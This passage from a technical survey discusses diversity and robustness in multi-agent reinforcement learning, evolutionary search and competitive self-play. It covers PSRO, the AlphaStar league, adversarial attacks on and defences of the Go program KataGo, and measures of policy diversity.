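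Independence is valuable when one surviving agent is enough, as in a search for an exit, or when users need a steady average, as in traffic control. It does harm when every agent has to work. If each agent fails 10% of the time, a chain of ten independent agents breaks 65% of the time, while a chain of ten identical agents, which all fail together, breaks only 10% of the time.

In many multi-agent systems, all agents use the same network weights, which speeds up learning because each agent learns from the experience of all. Li and colleagues compared shared and separate weights across three algorithms and 18 tasks. Agents that shared weights often performed worse under disturbance and recovered less well afterwards. Li and colleagues suggest that these agents come to rely on the others following the same policy, and are therefore vulnerable when a disturbance affects the others. But sharing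 also tended to reduce performance without any disturbance, so part of the loss may reflect worse training rather than agents failing together. The researchers still recommend sharing weights among agents with the same capabilities and tasks.

### Evolutionary algorithms in changing environments

Designers of evolutionary algorithms have long dealt with problems that change during the search. *Analysis of diversity mechanisms for optimisation in dynamic environments* (Oliveto and Zarges, 2015) distinguishes methods that add variety after detecting a change from methods that maintain it throughout. Adding variety only after a change avoids its drawbacks in the meantime, but requires the algorithm to detect the change. One common way to add variety is to introduce *random immigrants*, which are randomly generated individuals. Other algorithms store past solutions, which is useful if old conditions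 return.

Oliveto and Zarges proved how several ways of maintaining variety perform on a test problem called Balance. A candidate solution is a string of $n$ bits, and the goal is to fill its first half with 1s from left to right. The second half brings a small extra reward, which alternates between favouring 1s and 0s. The goal never changes, but a string whose second half becomes almost all 1s or almost all 0s is trapped, because it would have to cross a wide band of strings that score zero to reach the goal.

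Earlier work had shown that frequent changes make this problem easier. If the extra reward flips every two generations, the second half stays mixed, and even an algorithm that keeps only one string finishes the first half efficiently. If flips are rare, that algorithm has time to fit the second half to the temporary reward and is likely to get trapped. The table shows the results for a population when changes are rare enough.

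| Method | How it works | Time to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No special method | The population drops its worst string | Exponential in $n$ for populations up to about $\sqrt{n}$ |
| Genotype diversity | The population accepts no exact duplicates | Also exponential for such populations |
| Crowding | A new string competes only with its parent | Inefficient at any population size |
| Fitness diversity | The population avoids strings with equal scores | Polynomial in $n$ if the population is large enough |
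| Fitness sharing with crowding | Similar strings split their score | Efficient with as few as two strings |

A method can preserve differences in a population without preserving the ones that matter after a change. A ban on duplicates allows strings that differ by only a few bits, and these can all end up in the same trap. Crowding keeps the lines of descent separate, but each line then evolves towards a trap independently.

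The ranking may not hold for other problems. *Populations can be essential in tracking dynamic optima* (2016) notes that the comparison covers one function and a low frequency of change. Balance was also a deliberately counterintuitive example, so its results are better evidence of what can happen than of what usually happens.

### Choosing a policy after the change

Reinforcement learning can combine variety and selection within one network. Derek and Isola (2021), in *Adaptable Agent Populations via a Generative Model of Policies*, trained a network that receives three extra numbers along with its observations. The numbers define a point on a sphere, and each point produces a different policy. Training maximises reward while keeping down a penalty for policies that act alike:

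$$L_{\text{div}} = \mathbb{E}_{s,\,i,\,j}\Big[\exp\big(-D_{KL}(\pi_i(s)\,\|\,\pi_j(s))\big)\Big]$$

$D_{KL}$ measures how much the action probabilities of policies $i$ and $j$ differ in the same state $s$. The penalty is 1 for policies that act identically and approaches 0 as they diverge.

Derek and Isola tested the method in Farmworld, a gridworld where agents get food from chickens and towers and earn a reward for each step they stay alive. After 30 million training steps, they changed the world in five ways. They left the network unchanged and searched the sphere for policies that kept agents alive longer. For comparison, they trained a network that took the same three numbers as input but had no penalty for similarity. The table gives lifetimes in steps for three of the changes.

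| Change | No penalty, before further training | No penalty, after 2,000 training episodes | With penalty, after 200 search episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wall separates agents from food | 40 | 40 | 47.5 |
| Food is in the far corner of a larger map | 60 | 60 | 74 |
| Food is rich but slow to return | 28.5 | 55.2 | 158 |

The lifetimes of 40 and 60 appear to be how long an agent lives if it never eats. Further training couldn't improve on them because the policy never found the food and so had no success to learn from. The diverse network already contained policies that consistently favoured particular directions. One tended to go up while its health was high and down when it was low, which happened to lead it around the wall. The policy that did best with slow-growing food waited until its health was low before eating.

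Those habits came from variety that barely reduced reward in training, where food was plentiful and lay in all directions. In a fourth alteration, chickens became poisonous, and the search found no policy that did very well. Derek and Isola suggest that a policy of ignoring chickens, which were half the food supply, would have lost too much reward in training to develop.

They then trained the network under a different rule, so that once an agent had eaten from one kind of source, it could gain nothing from the other. The policies divided into chicken eaters and tower eaters. When chickens became poisonous, a search among these policies reliably found ones that went only for towers. The training method was the same, but the policies it produced now differed in which food they sought, and the new conditions required that difference.

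The same approach helped against unfamiliar opponents in a small soccer game. Derek and Isola trained the networks in self-play and then selected a policy for each opponent. The diverse network did better than the ordinary one against every opponent they tried, and it was the only one that consistently beat a player that followed hand-written rules.

These results show adaptation but provide little evidence about zero-shot robustness, because the search needs up to a few hundred episodes under the new conditions. A policy picked at random from the sphere could easily walk away from the food.

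### A disturbance that returns

A team can also be diverse because its members follow different policies. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested whether this helps when the same disturbance happens twice. A joint connected a large agent to a small one, and the pair had to pass through two gaps in a wall. In one team both agents shared a policy, and in the other each had its own. The researchers ran each condition with six random seeds.

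For the first 100 rounds of training, either agent could fit through either gap. Both teams learned the task, and the two separate policies became nearly alike. Then one gap narrowed so that only the small agent could pass, and both teams' success rates fell to about 50%. Having separate policies gave no immediate protection, because nothing had yet rewarded the agents for behaving differently.

Over the next 600 rounds, the team with separate policies learned to send the large agent to the wide gap, while the other team never did. At round 700 both gaps were wide again, and both teams recovered. The separate policies remained different even though the task no longer required them to be. When the gap narrowed again at round 900, the team with separate policies kept its performance and the other team fell back to about 50%.

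The first disturbance therefore measured adaptation, and the second measured zero-shot robustness, which the team had gained only through the earlier experience. Keeping the skill also did not slow the team down, because sending the large agent to a particular gap does no harm when both are wide. If it had, the 200 easy rounds might have removed the skill.

The identical team was at a particular disadvantage because it couldn't assign roles by size. Some of its difficulty might have arisen because the policy had no information about which body it was controlling. In a separate foraging task, Bettini and colleagues gave a shared policy each agent's index number. This let it learn several roles, but it still did worse than policies that had to differ. They didn't report a test with index numbers for the gap task.

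Their simulated soccer teams show how a shared policy can depend on a starting layout. Each team had five players of different sizes and speeds, who started every training match in a fixed formation. When the researchers lined the players up in random order, players with separate policies kept their roles. Players with a shared policy all followed the same strategy, because that policy had assigned roles by starting position. Relying on position is a shortcut like the one in Pong, and here separate policies removed the need for it.

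### The cost of keeping variety

Keeping variety in reserve usually lowers average performance while conditions stay the same. In the two-strategy example, keeping the weaker strategy at 10% of the population lowers average fitness by 0.005, or about 0.5%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often conditions reverse. A population that never lets the weaker strategy fall below 10% needs 45 generations after a reversal to bring that strategy, now the favoured one, to half the population, compared with 100 for a population that lets it fall to 0.75%. On balance, the larger reserve gives higher average fitness if reversals come more often than about once every 675 generations.

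Variation similarly reduces the number of surviving offspring in the rescue model. With $w = 4$ and $P = 1$, a population whose average trait is optimal has about 11% fewer surviving offspring than one in which every member has the optimal trait. Walters (2019) also describes existing genetic variation as a burden on fitness that can still help a population respond rapidly to change.

Selection is therefore most likely to leave alternatives that had little disadvantage before the change, so a population can't count on already having one that had a large disadvantage. Orr and Unckless calculated the effect for the earlier example with 10,000 members and a mutation rate of one in a million. If the rare type had no disadvantage before the change, the copies that mutation and chance had left in the population gave a 10.5% probability of rescue. If it had a 1% disadvantage, the probability was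 2.2%.

Diversity can also reduce performance in learning systems. On Farmworld's fifth alteration, where an agent had to harvest nearby towers quickly, the network without the diversity penalty did better. Derek and Isola think this was because the task was closest to the training conditions. They also warn that the penalty can produce "bad apples", policies that take unrewarding actions merely to be different. In Bettini and colleagues' soccer experiments, a moderate amount of difference between teammates worked best. In five-a-side matches where players could kick the ball, teams with no limit on their differences failed to learn the task because they didn't share basic skills.

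A developer can keep varied policies without lowering current performance by deploying the best one and storing the others. The stored policies still take compute to train and to test after a change, and their recorded scores may be wrong under the new conditions. *Dynamic Quality-Diversity Search* (2024) addresses the outdated scores with algorithms that update an archive of varied solutions when the environment changes.

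## Competitive games: cycles, forgetting and champions with hidden weaknesses

In a competitive game, a stored policy's score can go out of date even when the rules stay the same, because the score depends on the opponents. A policy can beat every opponent it currently meets and still lose to an older or weaker one that its training no longer includes.

### Rock-paper-scissors and forgetting

In rock-paper-scissors, let a win count as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. Suppose the first version of a policy always plays rock, and each new version trains until it beats the previous one. The second version plays paper, the third plays scissors and the fourth plays rock again. Each new version beats its predecessor by the largest possible margin, yet the fourth is identical to the first. In a *non-transitive* game like this, A can beat B and B can beat C without A beating C.

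*Exploitability* measures progress independently of the current opponent. It is the average score that a best response earns against a policy, beyond what it would earn against perfect play. In rock-paper-scissors, a best response to perfect play earns 0 on average. A policy that always plays rock therefore has an exploitability of 1, and one that plays rock and paper half the time each has 0.5. Playing each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0. If both players do this, they are in a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone. The four versions above all have an exploitability of 1, so by this measure training has made no progress.

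A learner can also lose a counter-strategy that it will need again. Suppose it follows the replicator equation, starts with equal probabilities and meets an opponent that plays only paper. Rock returns −1, paper 0 and scissors 1. After five units of time, the probability of rock has fallen to about 1 in 22,000. If the opponent then switches to scissors, rock wins, but it takes another ten units of time to become as likely as scissors again. For most of that period, the learner plays scissors and draws games that it could win with rock.

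Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *Pick Your Battles*, proved that improving against one opponent causes no such conflict if skill is a single rating. Let $f(v)$ be the rating of policy $v$, and suppose its result against opponent $w$ depends only on the difference in ratings:

$$\phi(v,w) = \sigma\big(f(v)-f(w)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is an increasing function. The change in $v$'s parameters that most improves this result points in the direction of

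$$\nabla_v\, \phi(v,w) = \sigma'\big(f(v)-f(w)\big)\,\nabla f(v)$$

The opponent affects only the factor $\sigma'$, which is positive. Training against any opponent therefore moves the policy in the same direction, and a small improvement against one is an improvement against all. The choice of opponent still affects how fast the policy learns, because $\sigma'$ can be close to zero against a much stronger player.

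Rock-paper-scissors has no such ratings, since paper would have to rank above rock, rock above scissors and scissors above paper. Training against rock moves a policy towards paper and makes it worse against scissors. If the policy trains against several opponents at once, these effects can cancel out.

### The spinning top

Most games combine differences in skill with some cycles. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki et al., 2020) proposes a spinning top as a general picture of this mixture. Height stands for skill, and width stands for the extent of the cycles among strategies at each level of skill. The top is widest at middling skill and narrows to a point where play is nearly perfect.

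In a simple version, every policy has a skill rating and one of three styles, which beat each other in a circle. The winning margin is the difference in skill plus a bonus for having the style that beats the opponent's. At middling skill the bonus is 3, so a learner that switches to the style that beats its predecessor's each round could lose a point of skill every time and still win by 2. Near the top the bonus might be only 0.1, so a learner that keeps winning by a clear margin must be gaining skill.

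A pool that contains all three styles prevents the learner from cycling among them. With a bonus of 3, a policy can beat all three only if its skill exceeds theirs by more than 3. On this account, a pool of varied opponents helps most in the middle of training, and self-play may be enough near the top of the skill range. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that this also implies a very strong policy should rarely lose to a much weaker one, though their own results in Go are a striking exception.

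### Policy-Space Response Oracles

Lanctot and colleagues introduced *Policy-Space Response Oracles*, or PSRO, in the same paper that measured joint-policy correlation. PSRO builds a pool of policies and keeps the old ones. In each round, it plays the members against one another and records the average results in a payoff table. It then uses this table to calculate a mixture, which gives each member a probability. The mixture is usually a Nash equilibrium of the smaller game in which players can pick only members of the pool.

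PSRO then trains a new policy against opponents drawn from the pool with these probabilities. It aims for a best response to the whole mixture, so beating only the latest policy may not be enough. Finally, PSRO adds the new policy to the pool, extends the table and starts the next round. In rock-paper-scissors, it goes through the following steps.

| Pool | Mixture | Best response | Best response's average score |
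|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock 100% | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Paper 100% | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Any move | 0 |

In the second round, rock has zero weight in the mixture because paper beats it. But rock stays in the pool, and PSRO uses it again once scissors is added. Self-play against only the latest version would have to relearn rock.

The size of each win also affects the mixture. If rock's win over scissors counted 2 instead of 1, the equilibrium would be a quarter rock, half paper and a quarter scissors. Choosing the mixture in other ways turns the same loop into different training methods. For example, putting all the probability on the newest policy gives a form of self-play.

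In a finite game with exact best responses, PSRO must eventually reach an equilibrium, because every round either adds a strategy that the pool lacked or finds that no player can gain by switching strategies. But it may need a very large number of strategies. A pool of 100 policies has 4,950 pairings to test, and each new policy requires its own training run. In large games, the "best response" is only the best policy that reinforcement learning found. If training misses a counter-strategy, PSRO can stop with the pool still vulnerable to it.

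### Why a more diverse pool can be easier to exploit

It may seem natural to reward the new policies in PSRO for being different. Greater diversity does not guarantee lower exploitability, however, as a measure that Garnelo and colleagues use can illustrate. Let $p_i$ be the probability of policy $i$ in the pool's equilibrium mixture, and $A_{ij}$ its average score against policy $j$. The *effective diversity* of the pool is

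$$d = \sum_{i,j} p_i\, p_j \max(A_{ij}, 0)$$

$d$ counts the ways members of the mixture beat one another, weighted by how often they meet. It is zero if one policy dominates the pool.

An extended version of rock-paper-scissors has two more options. "Dynamite" beats each of the three ordinary moves by 1. A "cautious" policy loses to each ordinary move by 0.1 and to dynamite by 0.2.

| Pool | Effective diversity | Exploitability of the mixture |
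|---|---|---|
| Cautious policy only | 0 | 0.2 |
| Cautious policy, rock, paper, scissors | 0.33 | 1 |
| Dynamite only | 0 | 0 |

In the second pool, the equilibrium plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each and never uses the cautious policy, which loses slightly to all three. The three kinds of win each have weight 1/9, so the diversity is 1/3. But dynamite beats this mixture by 1, so adding varied policies has made the mixture five times as exploitable. The least exploitable pool contains a single policy, so its diversity is zero.

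This can happen because the measure uses only games within the pool, whereas exploitability also depends on policies outside it. The larger pool still contains the safer, cautious policy, but the payoff table gives no reason to choose it. A best-response search would find dynamite in the next round and add it, which would help more here than adding another policy that merely differs from the rest.

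### The AlphaStar league

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, used separate agents to search for weaknesses. Its league contained three kinds of learner. *Main agents* were meant to become strong players and trained against themselves and other members of the league. *Main exploiters* trained to beat the main agents and did not need to play well against anyone else. *League exploiters* looked for strategies that the league as a whole handled badly. The league kept copies of earlier policies as opponents, so a main agent that forgot an old defence would start losing to them again.

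The main agents faced some past opponents more often than others. Garnelo and colleagues describe a softmax rule that selects opponents more often the better they do against the main agent. Suppose three opponents beat the main agent in 10%, 50% and 90% of games. If the rule divides these rates by 0.2 before applying the softmax, it selects the opponents 2%, 12% and 87% of the time, so the main agent practises mostly against its hardest opponent and occasionally plays the others.

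Garnelo and colleagues explain the reason for such a league through the worst case. Ideally, a developer would judge policy $v$ by its lowest score against any possible opponent:

$$\min_{w \in \text{all opponents}} \phi(v,w) \;\le\; \min_{w \in \text{pool}} \phi(v,w)$$

In a large game, researchers can measure only the right-hand side, and any error in it makes the policy look stronger than it is. An exploiter is useful because it can lower this estimate towards the true worst case. But a policy may still have weaknesses that the exploiter failed to find.

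### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak player

KataGo is the strongest open-source program for the board game Go. It learns mainly through self-play and searches ahead before each move. The amount of search is measured in *visits*, and around 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play.

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo. They could query KataGo's network but not see its weights, and the adversary could only make legal moves. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 97% of games against a 2022 network that used 4,096 visits, and still won 72% when KataGo used ten million.

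The adversary wins because KataGo incorrectly evaluates certain ring-shaped groups of stones, which is why researchers call the attack "cyclic". The adversary plays Go poorly enough that amateurs can beat it, although KataGo beats professionals. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out themselves.

A player with a high rating against ordinary opponents can still lose almost every game to a much weaker one. But this result does not show that cycles are common among strong Go players, so the spinning top may still describe most match-ups.

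Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already introduced, was to start at most a few tenths of a percent of self-play games from positions like those in the attack. The original adversary's win rate fell to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary further, with 8% of the compute used for the defence, and its win rate rose to 92%.

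The second defence consisted of nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a weakness and KataGo trained to resist it. In each defensive round, 18% of the games were against the latest adversary and the rest were self-play. The third defence replaced KataGo's usual convolutional network, which processes the board by combining small local patterns, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The win rates of new attacks depended heavily on how much the defender searched.

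| Defended program | Attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra positions, December 2023 | Retrained adversary | 4,096 | 65% |
| Extra positions, December 2023 | Same adversary | 65,536 | 27% |
| Extra positions, May 2024 | Later adversary | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Last adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | New adversary | 512 | 81% |
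| Nine rounds | Same new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained adversary | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, the research team's own summary. The new adversary in the fifth and sixth rows used less than 5% of the compute used for the defender. Its poor result at 4,096 visits shows that the nine rounds made KataGo harder to attack, but the 42% above it shows that more search was not a complete defence.

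The final defender failed because its defences did not carry over to new versions of the attack, even though people find the different versions about equally easy to handle. Forgetting doesn't explain these failures, since the defender still beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds. It could probably do so because its training data still included games from every round. Keeping every past opponent in the training pool can therefore still leave a policy vulnerable to a close variant of one of them.

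Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defences. They suggest that faster ways of finding varied attacks might eventually produce a robust program. But they also found an attack unrelated to ring-shaped groups that won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. A large collection of cyclic attacks might not have helped against it.

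The result with the vision transformer counts against the idea that convolutional networks cause the weakness. Even without retraining, the original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. *ResTNet* (2024) proposed combining the two kinds of network as a defence, and Tseng and colleagues describe such a hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only meets an opponent with its own strength and way of reasoning may never have to correct a mistake that both of them make. They did not test this hypothesis by training a comparable Go program with PSRO or a league. They also mention that the cause could lie in deep learning more generally.

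AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that KataGo now has a stronger network based on transformers. The earlier experiment gives no reason to assume that this change alone removes the weakness.

Recent games against people fit the same pattern of great strength with possible gaps. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), but he was not confident of winning consistently even with that handicap. A month later, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reported that the Go champion Ke Jie had said in a livestream that people can beat top programs by deliberately playing in a chaotic, seemingly foolish way. This was a remark rather than a test, but it is consistent with experts' earlier success in copying the attack.

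### Capture the flag with evolving programs

Fixed opponents can also mislead a search that writes programs instead of adjusting a neural network. In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated game in which two teams of three boats try to capture each other's flag. A language model repeatedly rewrote programs of 500 to 1,700 lines, and an evaluator selected the better ones by their results against a set of opponents.

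The team compared its system, FAMOU, with two existing systems, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve. All three started with the same four handwritten strategies and ran for 400 iterations. The existing systems used a fixed set of opponents, whereas FAMOU added each new champion to the set. The table gives win rates averaged over three runs, against five opponents used in the search (seen) and five that were not (unseen). Some of the figures for seen opponents are derived from the published overall and unseen win rates.

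| System | Language model | Seen opponents | Unseen opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78% | 34% |
| OpenEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69% | 31% |
| FAMOU | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74% | 62% |
| ShinkaEvolve | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 52% | 34% |
| OpenEvolve | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 45% | 26% |
| FAMOU | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 78% | 53% |

With DeepSeek, ShinkaEvolve looked slightly better than FAMOU against the opponents it had trained on, but won little more than half as often against new ones. A developer who tested only against the training opponents would have chosen the less robust program.

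Besides adding champions, FAMOU also differed by giving more weight to the opponent that the current champion performed worst against, and by confirming promising programs in 20 games per opponent instead of relying on three. The longer test may be especially important. Scores from three games had almost no relation to scores from longer tests, so a search that relies on three-game scores will often select a lucky program.

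Li and colleagues removed each feature in turn and ran each version once. The combined score, which reflects both wins and margins, fell from 0.521 to 0.450 without the added champions and to 0.385 without the longer tests. Only the drop without the longer tests was statistically significant on its own. With all three features removed, the score was 0.432, higher than with only the longer tests removed, so the separate effects are hard to interpret.

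The main comparison also gives FAMOU an advantage. All the systems had the same number of iterations, but FAMOU used extra compute for its longer tests and larger set of opponents, and the researchers were evaluating their own system. However, its program came first in the hardware round-robin of an outside competition and third in the simulated one. The results are stronger evidence for varied and reliable testing during selection than for adding champions in particular.

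### Strong results without a pool

Strong play doesn't always require a population of opponents. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a policy for an online strategy game in which players expand across a partly hidden map and try to capture the enemy's base. The policy trained only against its current self, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost.

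It then competed in the public ranking for two months. It was first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games. It beat the two highest-rated people by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. It also beat an older bot, whose training had included a population of three models, by 22 games to 1.

The two bots in the last result differed in their networks, rewards and amount of training, so the result is not a fair test of population training. Straka and colleagues did not train a version of their own agent against a pool. Their results show that an agent can beat the best human players at this game without a pool, but not whether a pool would have helped.

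The agent that Straka and colleagues deployed also had a limited kind of memory, because its weights were a running average over roughly the last thousand training iterations. They suggest that this average keeps some behaviour that is no longer useful to the latest version in self-play. After the early part of training, the averaged network was stronger than the latest version by a mean of 65 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 59% against it. Averaging takes far fewer resources than storing and training against a pool, but it can't preserve strategies from far back in training.

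None of the agent's reported matches were against an adversary trained specifically to beat it. One top player had 256 games to look for a weakness, a tougher test than a single match. But professionals had also failed to beat KataGo in ordinary play, and only a targeted search exposed the cyclic weakness.

Researchers have measured exploitability directly in smaller games. Straka and colleagues cite work by Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, who found that well-tuned policy gradient methods with a simple regulariser could match or beat PSRO in small games with hidden information. This is better evidence than a high ranking that a pool is unnecessary, because it comes from measuring the best response to each policy. It does not show that the result would hold in a game the size of Go.

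The card game Big 2 allows a more direct comparison of training opponents. Four players race to get rid of their cards, so equally good players each win 25% of games on average. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, trained policies with PPO against their current selves, against a pool that included up to 20 earlier versions, or only against a handwritten program called Smart. The table shows how often each policy won against three copies of a handwritten program.

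| Training opponents | Against random play | Against a simple greedy program | Against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Pool of earlier versions | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

Training only against Smart produced the worst results, even against Smart. Patwa suggests that a fixed opponent keeps leading the game into the same few kinds of situation. Earlier versions bring more variety, but the learner also spends time on opponents it can already beat.

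The advantage over the pool is small. Against Smart it is 2.9 points, with a standard error of about 2.2 points from chance in the test games alone, since each result comes from 1,000 games. Each policy also came from a single training run. Current-policy training also did better than the pool with a second learning algorithm, which makes the finding somewhat more convincing.

The pool-trained policy probably also had fewer decisions to learn from in the same number of games. When the current policy plays all four seats, the learner can use the decisions from all of them, but in games with earlier versions it uses only those from the seats the current policy controls. Training lasted less than a day on a laptop, and Patwa notes that a pool might improve robustness over a longer run. Games against the handwritten opponents can't settle that question, because none of those opponents adapts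 to the policy it is playing.

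## How diversity is measured and what the measures miss

The measure of effective diversity in the dynamite example counted the ways members of a pool beat one another. Other measures compare the actions policies choose, the course of whole episodes, or the scores policies earn with the same co-players. A population can look varied on one measure and uniform on another. None of these measures compares network weights, because networks with different weights can behave identically. For example, swapping two internal units of a network along with their connections changes the list of weights without changing the policy's actions.

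### Different actions in the same state

McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, introduced a measure called *expected action variation*. They collect a pool of states from simulated episodes and estimate how likely each policy is to choose each action in each state. For policies $i$ and $j$ in state $s$, the difference is

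$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\pi_i(a\mid s)-\pi_j(a\mid s)\big|$$

and the measure averages this over all states and all pairs. It is 0 if the policies have the same probabilities everywhere and 1 if they never have an action in common. If one cook goes left 80% of the time and another goes left 30% of the time, the difference is 0.5.

McKee and colleagues describe the average as the probability that two members choose different actions. This is exact only for deterministic policies. Two identical policies that each choose left or right with equal probability have a difference of 0, but their actions differ half the time. In Overcooked, the average rose from 0.15 in populations of two to 0.54 in populations of eight. An average over pairs doesn't rise just because there are more pairs, so the policies in the larger populations did differ more from one another.

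Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, developed a measure for continuous actions such as steering angles. For $n$ agents and a set $O$ of observations it is

$$\mathrm{SND} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)\,|O|}\sum_{i<j}\;\sum_{o\in O} W_2\big(\pi_i(o),\pi_j(o)\big)$$

The Wasserstein distance $W_2$ is the least effort needed to reshape one probability distribution into another. If two drivers steer at 10 and 14 degrees on average, with the same standard deviation, the distance is 4 degrees. The KL divergence, which Derek and Isola used in their penalty for similar policies, is 8 if that standard deviation is 1 degree, but 800 if it is 0.1. It grows without limit as the policies become less random, even though the drivers still steer 4 degrees apart on average.

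System Neural Diversity is measured in the same units as the agents' actions, so values from different tasks aren't comparable. In the two-a-side soccer experiments by Bettini and colleagues, the best diversity level was 0.2 when players could only move and 0.75 when they could also kick. *Graph-SND* (2026) notes that the formula also requires all agents to have the same kinds of observation and action.

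Both measures depend on which states the researchers sample. Two driving policies that differ only on ice have a distance of zero if every test episode takes place on a dry road. Randomly generated states might include ice, but Bettini, Shankar and Prorok object that policies may have had no training in such states.

Different actions can also have the same effect. An agent that walks into a wall ends up in the same place as one that stands still, although the measured difference between their actions is 1, the maximum. *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this wasted diversity. It also describes the opposite error. Suppose two agents follow different policies and swap them halfway through an episode. Both agents have the same average policy over the episode, so a measure that compares those averages gives zero, even though the agents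 followed different policies throughout.

### Different trajectories

A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in an episode. Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, based their measure on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which for $n$ policies is

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{\tau} P(\tau\mid\pi_i)\,\log\frac{P(\tau\mid\pi_i)}{\bar P(\tau)}$$

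Here $P(\tau\mid\pi_i)$ is the probability that policy $i$ produces trajectory $\tau$, and $\bar P(\tau)$ is the average of this probability over all policies. The divergence measures how much one trajectory reveals about which policy produced it. It is zero if the policies are indistinguishable and reaches its maximum, $\log n$, if no two policies ever produce the same trajectory.

Two deterministic policies reach the maximum divergence for a pair, $\log 2$, even if they choose the same action in 399 of an episode's 400 steps, because their trajectories are never identical. Lupu and colleagues therefore added a setting that gives less weight to distant steps. At one extreme the measure compares whole trajectories, and at the other it compares one step at a time and averages the results. In this example the step-by-step version gives 1/400 of the maximum.

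### Different scores with the same co-players

The payoff tables from PSRO provide another way to compare policies. Each row lists one policy's average scores against a common set of opponents. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*, measure how much a new policy adds by the distance from its row, $\mathbf a$, to the nearest mixture of the existing rows:

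$$\min_{\beta}\,\big\|A^{\top}\beta-\mathbf a\big\|^2,\qquad \beta_k\ge 0,\quad \sum_k\beta_k=1$$

$A$ is the payoff table of the existing pool and $\beta_k$ is the weight of policy $k$ in the mixture.

In rock-paper-scissors, the payoffs against the three pure moves give rock the row $(0,-1,1)$, paper $(1,0,-1)$ and scissors $(-1,1,0)$. If the pool contains rock and paper, the nearest mixture to scissors is half of each, with the row $(0.5,-0.5,0)$, and the squared distance is 4.5. A policy that plays rock and paper equally often has a distance of zero, but it differs from both members by 0.5 under the action measure.

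The result depends on which opponents are in the table. If rock is the only opponent, a policy that plays paper half the time and scissors the other half averages 0, just like rock, so the measure treats the two policies as the same.

### The effective number of types

Once researchers have sorted a population into types, they can count the types in a way that allows for how common each one is. If type $i$ has share $p_i$, the *effective number* of types is the exponential of the entropy:

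$$D = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

The effective number of strategies, which is the exponential of the entropy, is exactly 4 when four strategies are equally common. If their shares are instead 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the common strategy contributes $-0.97\ln 0.97\approx 0.030$ to the entropy, and each rare one contributes $-0.01\ln 0.01\approx 0.046$. The total is 0.168, so the effective number is $e^{0.168}\approx 1.18$. By this measure, the population is only slightly more varied than one with a single strategy.

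Ecologists use a whole family of such numbers, called Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to rare types:

$$D_q = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

With $q=0$, the formula counts the types present, which gives 4 in the example. As $q$ approaches 1, it becomes the exponential of the entropy. With $q=2$, it is one divided by the chance that two random draws are the same type, which gives 1.06 in the example. This is the same chance that determined how often separate self-play runs agree.

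The three rare strategies may matter a great deal after a shock. Suppose a rule change makes the common strategy useless but one of the rare ones still works. A developer who tests all the policies needs only one copy of it. The surviving strategy also helps a population that adapts by copying. With the mutation rate and decline in Orr and Unckless's rescue example, existing copies matter more than new mutations once their share exceeds 0.01%. Each rare strategy here has a share of 1%.

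Counting types also requires someone to decide where one type ends and the next begins. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, avoid this by starting from a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair of items. These similarities form a matrix $K$, with 1s on the diagonal. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, the score is

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big)$$

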